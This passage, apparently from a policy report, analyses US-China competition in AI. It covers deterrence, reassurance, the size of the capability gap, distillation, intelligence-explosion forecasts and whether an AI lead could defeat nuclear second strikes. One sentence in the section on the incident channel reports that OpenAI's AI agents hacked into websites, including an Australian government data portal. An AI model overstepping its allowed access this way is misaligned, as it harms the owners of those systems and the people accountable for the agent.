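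In MAIM's defence, most steps on its escalation ladder stop well short of war. That makes the lower steps believable, but they are also the easiest for a determined government to withstand. Sabotage could therefore be too weak to stop the leader yet provocative enough to start a war. Better security has a similar drawback, because the harder it is to spy on a project or damage it quietly, the more a frightened rival has to rely on missiles.

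### How a leader might reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the leader could remove the motive for an attack. They imagine that the United States keeps building advanced AI but convinces other countries that it would never use the technology to threaten their survival.

A promise of this kind is hard to believe for two reasons. It has to hold after the United States has become so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Intentions can also change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may want more when more becomes possible.

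Patell and Guest study the problem with a simple game. One country is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only it knows whether it would exploit it. It can signal good faith, and its rival then decides whether to attack before it is too late. The signal works only if it commits the country to a penalty for breaking its promise that is at least as large as what it would gain. If exploiting the advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 60 would not deter it, and public embarrassment is unlikely to be enough. Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help either, because an aggressive country has even more reason to avoid being attacked and will spend the money too.

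Patell and Guest still think several modest steps together might do some good. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. It could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that rely on AI, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They acknowledge that these steps could backfire, because making rules for AI superweapons suggests that a government expects to have them.

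Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like their stronger ideas today. Under one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Under another, it would build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. In November, Trump said he would not even let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

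Partial reassurance can be enough, though, because rivals are uncertain too. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their government. They would see a 15% risk of being destroyed this way. If American conduct brought the second figure down to 20%, the risk would fall to 6%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish.

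### What Trump and Xi set up

The two governments have begun with talks, the easiest form of reassurance. When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would come "by November 2026", while China called them the AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Officials had held a first round during trade consultations a few days before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

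The incident channel is meant for the kind of misunderstanding that Rendall and colleagues fear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to sensitive Chinese infrastructure, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked, how would Washington convince Beijing that it was not deliberate?

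A phone line would help only if both sides answered it. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would take the call. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 it agreed to restore the line, but the two sides made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

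Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. News reports of the meeting mention no separate session of the Dialogue, and the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange that both governments had promised. Earlier that month, Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, had said he also expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A separate military working group on crisis communication held its first meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3.

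Back in Washington on November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details or date. Bessent told CNBC the same day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA noted that no written statement included that agreement. Xi had said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing had objected.

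The understanding on military decisions would reduce the danger of machines starting or escalating a war if the two armed forces kept to it, and the incident channel could prevent some accidents. Neither limits how quickly anyone may build more capable AI, which is the part of the problem that concerns Katzke and Futerman most. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Chan as saying that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

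### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing reply that if one country holds back, the other will gain the advantage. Bessent made a version of this argument in the same CNBC interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks.

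Katzke and Futerman state the case for racing fairly, with an example. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. The example leaves out war, but adding a 5% chance that China attacks first raises the risk of going ahead to only about 14.5%, which is still lower than the risk of holding back. Holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to, say, 8%.

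Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each country most wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so any agreement collapses. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
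|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text describes this version.) With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to provide that much confidence.

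The result depends heavily on the payoff of zero for holding back while the other country races. Katzke and Futerman set this only slightly below the payoff when both countries race. Advocates of racing think holding back alone would be far worse, because a country that races at least has a chance of winning. If the payoff for holding back alone were minus 50, the United States would need to be about 86% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. Much of the disagreement between advocates of racing and their critics is about this payoff.

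If those who favour racing are closer to the truth, inspections would have to be good. Katzke and Futerman think they could be, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools built on the same models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

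Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for similar reasons. They think armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger of a race would be enough to keep states to a treaty once their leaders understood it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

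Aschenbrenner gave a better version of the racers' answer, in which the United States would build a comfortable lead and then use part of it for safety, slowing down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a lot. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American safety rules or be forced to accept them without unbearable losses to Americans. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump.

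Some kinds of restraint would not give rivals an advantage. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to publish what they learn about keeping AI under control, whether or not anyone reciprocates. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But AI safety methods are sometimes harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, also made chatbots good enough to sell.

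## How long a lead would last

Whether the United States could hold back without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly China could catch up. Estimates of the gap made in 2026 range from about one month to nine. Most are defensible because they measure different things.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

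The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the AI Action Plan directed to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

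Test scores can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found that the gap on a public test called LiveBench fell from 15% earlier in the year to a record low of 3% in October. DeepSeek's best score on the test was 81.1, and Anthropic's was 83.4.

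Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader.

### Why the estimates disagree

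An average of mostly mathematics tests would make China appear to have caught up, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On a mostly private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On an unpublished programming test written by CAISI, they scored 44% and 78%.

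CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

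The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 only about two months behind, but a developer can pick tests that suit its model, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, which is a reason to check its work, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

Chinese models are also closer on some kinds of work than on others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. They did worse on harder tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack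 on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about 20. Such a gap would matter to an intelligence agency but hardly at all to a country that wants AI for office work.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. For Kimi K3 in July, the gap measured this way was 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Strategists need a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The blogger forecast that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model,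 nine to 11 months after its April release.

Mythos also shows how unreleased models hide the size of the gap. Anthropic's staff were using a version of it by February 24, but the public didn't get a model with about the same score, Claude Fable 5, until around June 9. In between, comparisons of public models would have understated Anthropic's position by up to three and a half months. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing before release, so public comparisons probably understate the American lead. Nobody outside the companies, including the Chinese government, knows by how much.

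### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier job than a leader because it already knows what is possible, as DeepSeek did when it matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. Methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Open weights let any developer start from a competitor's finished model, but the leading American companies keep their best weights secret, so this mostly helps followers catch up with one another. Spies can also steal weights and methods (see "Protecting model weights from theft").

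Distillation is the shortcut that American officials complain about most. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now often use a stronger model to create training data for a weaker one, such as worked solutions to thousands of programming problems. They can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

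OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for this purpose, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese groups of hiding such campaigns behind proxy accounts (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

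The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made their statement about billions of copied tokens in a joint advisory published on September 8. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (MeriTalk). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026)) and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

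The Commerce Ministry in Beijing rejected these complaints. Several Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports.

The agencies' figures show that the practice was widespread, but not how much it helped. A few billion tokens is tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024. A small amount of good material can teach a model a lot, though. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, written mostly by its own reasoning model, R1, to teach smaller models to reason. Millions of exchanges with Claude or GPT could plausibly help a great deal.

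But distillation can copy only what appears in the stronger model's outputs, and American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this is one reason Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest cyber tasks. A leader could also end the copying by no longer selling its best models, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

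### What keeps followers behind

The leaders' biggest advantage is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More compute helps with research and also lets a developer run more copies of the finished model, an advantage that capability tests don't measure. If China had a model as good as the best American one tomorrow, the United States could still run about 16 times as many copies.

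American export controls are meant to preserve this advantage, but the evidence on whether they work is mixed. In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the narrowing gap on LiveBench raised doubts about the controls. In November, a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware suggested they were working. It said Zhipu had delayed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips after Washington tightened the rules on renting them in Asian data centres. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware thought the gap might now reach nine months.

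Two months is too short to settle the matter. Artificial Analysis changed its tests at about the same time and added one for how often models make things up. Chinese models do poorly on it, so part of the apparent widening comes from the new tests. Over a longer period the gap has hardly changed. The controls date from October 2022. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and they now trail by six to nine. The controls have not widened the lead, but they may have kept it from shrinking. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to do without American chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

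### What a few months are worth

A three-month lead means little if technology advances at its usual pace, but it could mean a lot if AI speeds up the rest of science. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of ordinary progress. At that speed, the leader would need to be two years ahead to match the roughly 20-year advantage the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The table shows how these figures change with the speed of progress.

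| Speed of progress | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of an 8-month lead | Lead needed for a 20-year advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 months | 8 months | 20 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 2 years | 6 years 8 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 6 years 8 months | 2 years |
| 30 times | 7.5 years | 20 years | 8 months |
| 100 times | 25 years | 67 years | about 10 weeks |

If progress ran at 30 times its ordinary speed, today's American lead would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq, but at three times it would be worth only two years of ordinary progress. Much of the disagreement over whether a lead could be decisive is therefore about how much progress would speed up, which nobody has been able to measure.

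The speed in the table is for technology in general, including weapons. AI itself may improve much faster, because software can be rewritten in an afternoon, whereas a new missile needs test flights. Using the table to convert an estimate of AI research speed into a military advantage would therefore be a mistake.

The table also assumes that the follower gets the same speed-up when it reaches the leader's starting point. A follower three months behind would then have each of the leader's inventions three months after the leader does, however advanced they are. The leader would have those three months to build and use a weapon before its rival could design the same one. If the follower stayed at the old pace instead, it would be more than nine years behind after the leader had spent a year at ten times the ordinary speed.

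### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The speeds in the lower rows would probably require AI to accelerate its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that it could. Its contributors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

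These are Anthropic's own figures, and 26% is still far from enough. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But the share is rising quickly and could soon be much larger.

Automation alone would give AI progress a one-off boost. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even as ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this by the returns to research effort. If returns are above one, the workforce of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up; if they are below one, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite highly uncertain estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about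 a year and a half.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks such forecasts assume far too much. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow all progress, that physical limits will constrain it, and that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. His best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is the chip industry, where research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

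The same example can support the other side. The industry increased its research effort about 18-fold, or roughly four doublings, to make up for the fall, and chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress could have sped up.

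Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. He notes that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model in which efficiency gains alone eventually stall on the tasks that AI still can't do. But Thorstad is arguing against growth that takes AI many orders of magnitude beyond people. A country needs much less than that for a useful lead, and his own example allows a tenfold speed-up.

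Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why the process probably wouldn't run away completely. Researchers usually start from an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on some power of current ability:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

Here *A* is ability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years.

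Ord points out that an AI has to build its successor before the successor can help. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model faster. Ord expects a period of acceleration to settle into fast but steady growth and then level off.

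In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He also warned that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year. His mathematics shows that, without strong assumptions, no measurement taken over a limited period can reveal whether growth will run away. A country might therefore not know whether its lead was about to become decisive until it had become so.

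Who would benefit depends on which part of the work AI takes over. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish better software, better chip designs, and the manufacture of more chips. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would be enough to produce accelerating progress. The chance rises to 75% with chip design added and 90% with manufacturing as well. These are rough judgements, but it is better established that training a model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

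A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best methods, which at present means the United States and perhaps a single American company. If chip design had to improve too, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have influence, because their companies make the chips and the machines that print them. If progress depended on building factories, power stations and robots, it would start more slowly, and a country that builds quickly could narrow the gap. Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states would do better in that case than in the other two, so an American lead in software could shrink just as AI progress was speeding up.

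## Whether a lead in AI can be turned into military superiority

A lead in AI gives a country military superiority only if the country can turn better software into weapons and operations that an opponent cannot counter. This is especially hard against a country with nuclear weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of essays published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. Before the nuclear age, such a country needed a powerful ally to survive a great power's attack, but North Korea doesn't need one because it could destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army.

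Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said this is why the United States has limited power over Russia despite having an economy about 15 times as large.

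The auction depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. To remove a rival's second strike, the leader in AI would have to destroy almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack, stop the rival from ordering a launch, or shoot down the missiles it launched in response.

### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Submarines can stay submerged for months, and seawater blocks radar, so hunters rely mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, such as underwater microphones, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow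 each submarine.

Researchers who have studied the use of AI, sensors and drones to hunt submarines mostly doubt that these would be enough to threaten missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that AI improves detection in only one way, by sorting the sounds picked up by passive sonar (microphones that listen without sending out a signal). Sanchez expects gradual gains and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use the same sensors and drones to protect their own submarines. Russia and China are well placed to do so because their submarines generally stay near home. A navy can also mislead the hunters by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

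Graham and Singer report in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, and a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Two British analysts it quotes doubt the claims because the system would need many connected layers of sensors and a lot of data on individual submarines. American missile submarines can reach China from far outside the western Pacific, so the network is a greater danger to the attack submarines that would fight near Taiwan.

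Submarines used to be easier to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even so, it was never able to destroy them all at once. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 20 submarines and mobile launchers, with a 95% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. At 99% each, that rises to 82%. Winter-Levy says a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

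### Finding launchers on land

AI is better suited to finding missiles on land than at sea. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks that drive between hiding places. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures for training software to recognise them. The software could shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bomb. Crews have usually moved their trucks at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in both conditions. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects a large enough constellation of these satellites to expose both launchers on land and submarines at sea.

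The defender has cheap countermeasures, though, and they don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, mentioned nets over roads and decoys that look and drive like launchers. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy 1,000 vehicles. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers while the attacker's view was blocked.

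### Missile defence

An attacker could miss a few enemy weapons and still avoid being hit if it could shoot down the missiles launched in return. Its defences would have less than half an hour to detect the launch, track missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

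Better software could predict a missile's path sooner and help tell warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on what enemy decoys look like, and an enemy can hide them or stage misleading tests. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors.

Fearon thinks that even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because countries would find other ways to deliver nuclear bombs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. A government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into the country. The attack supports Fearon's point about smuggling, but it also shows that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear force on the ground, since some of the bombers could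 carry nuclear weapons.

### Attacking command systems

A leader in AI might hack a rival's command network to block an order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and communication links, and some of them probably have flaws. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* also discusses "left of launch" attacks, which disable missiles before they take off.

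Hacking a country's nuclear command systems would probably only delay its use of the weapons, because they would still exist when it restored contact with them. The country might also be able to retaliate before then. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain an order to launch. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. A country can also disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons and their delivery systems can run on simple, old technology.

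An attacker could not rehearse any of this on the real target, because the victim might take a test for the start of a war. Fearon thinks the same problem applies to every part of a disarming strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work the first time, and he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably calculate the odds. He concludes that AI will not end mutual vulnerability unless it can do something like control minds.

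### If building became cheap

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike isn't feasible today, but thinks the main obstacle is money. The defender wins as long as it can add a missile for less than the attacker pays to stop it. If a country with much better AI could design and build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors far more cheaply, the attacker would gain the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

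Pimpale's own figures don't quite support his argument. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two cost the same, and the defender could still add decoys. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration. If AI did all that work for free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the old total, so costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also need much cheaper components and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect cheaper components. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

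The argument also holds only if the attacker keeps its lead while it builds tens of thousands of interceptors and launches them into space. A rival eight months behind would soon have the same cheaper methods and could use them to build more missiles. If the rival fell many years behind, Fearon's countermeasures would be much less reassuring, because the rival might not develop them in time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* claims that nuclear weapons only give a country time to find better protection, and that a country without comparable AI will not find it fast enough. Lalwani accepts that a very fast rise to superintelligence could change her conclusions.

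### What an advantage in cyber operations is worth

The best models already have some of the skills needed for cyber operations. An attacker has to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, move through the network to the systems that matter, and stay hidden until the right moment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws by itself. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models got much further than China's Kimi K3.

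Ordinary attackers are using AI too. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

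This suggests that attackers can cause trouble, and defenders can stop them, without the best model. But the agency could judge only the attacks that somebody had noticed. An intelligence service with the best model would choose harder targets and try to stay hidden, so the finding is weak evidence of what a government could do in a war.

Companies and governments have mostly responded by testing models, repairing software and warning potential victims. Repairs reduce the leader's military advantage. If a model finds a flaw in software that both countries use, the leader's government can have it fixed to protect its own people or keep it secret to use against the rival, but it can't do both for long. Hackers also need to keep their access to an enemy's network for months or years before a war, and a routine update can end that access.

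Russia's well-timed attack on the satellite company Viasat caused confusion at the start of the invasion of Ukraine but did not decide the campaign. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces relied on. Ukraine was soon using Starlink terminals instead.

Fearon thinks better cyber weapons could discourage war a little, because no commander could be sure that an enemy had not broken into his systems. He makes an exception for a one-sided advantage. If one country's AI could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable the enemy's communications, that country's conventional forces would become much more powerful, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether that is realistic.

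### AI on the battlefield in Ukraine and Iran

Fearon does expect AI to matter in conventional war, mainly by helping armies find and hit targets faster. He says early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. A country with such a lead might take some territory or stop a rival from taking it. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

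In Ukraine, AI has mostly played a narrow role in drones. Some drones have software that recognises a target and steers towards it over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. The software runs on a small, cheap chip and has little to do with frontier models. Manufacturing and quick feedback from soldiers mattered more than AI. Ukrainian units told drone makers what had failed, and the makers changed their designs within weeks.

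The Russians also learned quickly. In 2024 they began steering large numbers of drones through long fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam, and Ukraine copied the idea. Each innovation helped for a few months, but neither side made a decisive breakthrough with drones through 2025. Fearon would expect this, because better surveillance and targeting favour the defender, who can see attackers as they cross open ground.

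*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Such work includes sorting through images and intercepted messages and working out which targets to attack. A New Republic article credits AI-powered intelligence for the strikes on Iran's leadership, though this is the writer's view, not an official assessment.

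The Iran war is poor evidence for the military value of a better AI model. The United States had better AI than Iran, but it also had far better aircraft, satellites and missiles. It had beaten Iraq in 1991 with a similar advantage in equipment and no modern AI. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to escalate with. The war does show that the American armed forces can use AI in a real campaign, which is an advantage in adoption as much as in technology. Measuring how much the model itself matters would require a war between two armies with similar weapons and very different models, and there hasn't been one.

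### The Pentagon's bet on speed

The Pentagon's strategy puts adoption first, although it also requires the newest models. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered an "AI-first" transformation of the armed forces. The strategy, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says the department must treat adoption rates and the time needed for improvements as "decisive variables".

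Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also sets up seven projects, each of which had six months to produce its first demonstration. One develops AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", and a third gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading models.

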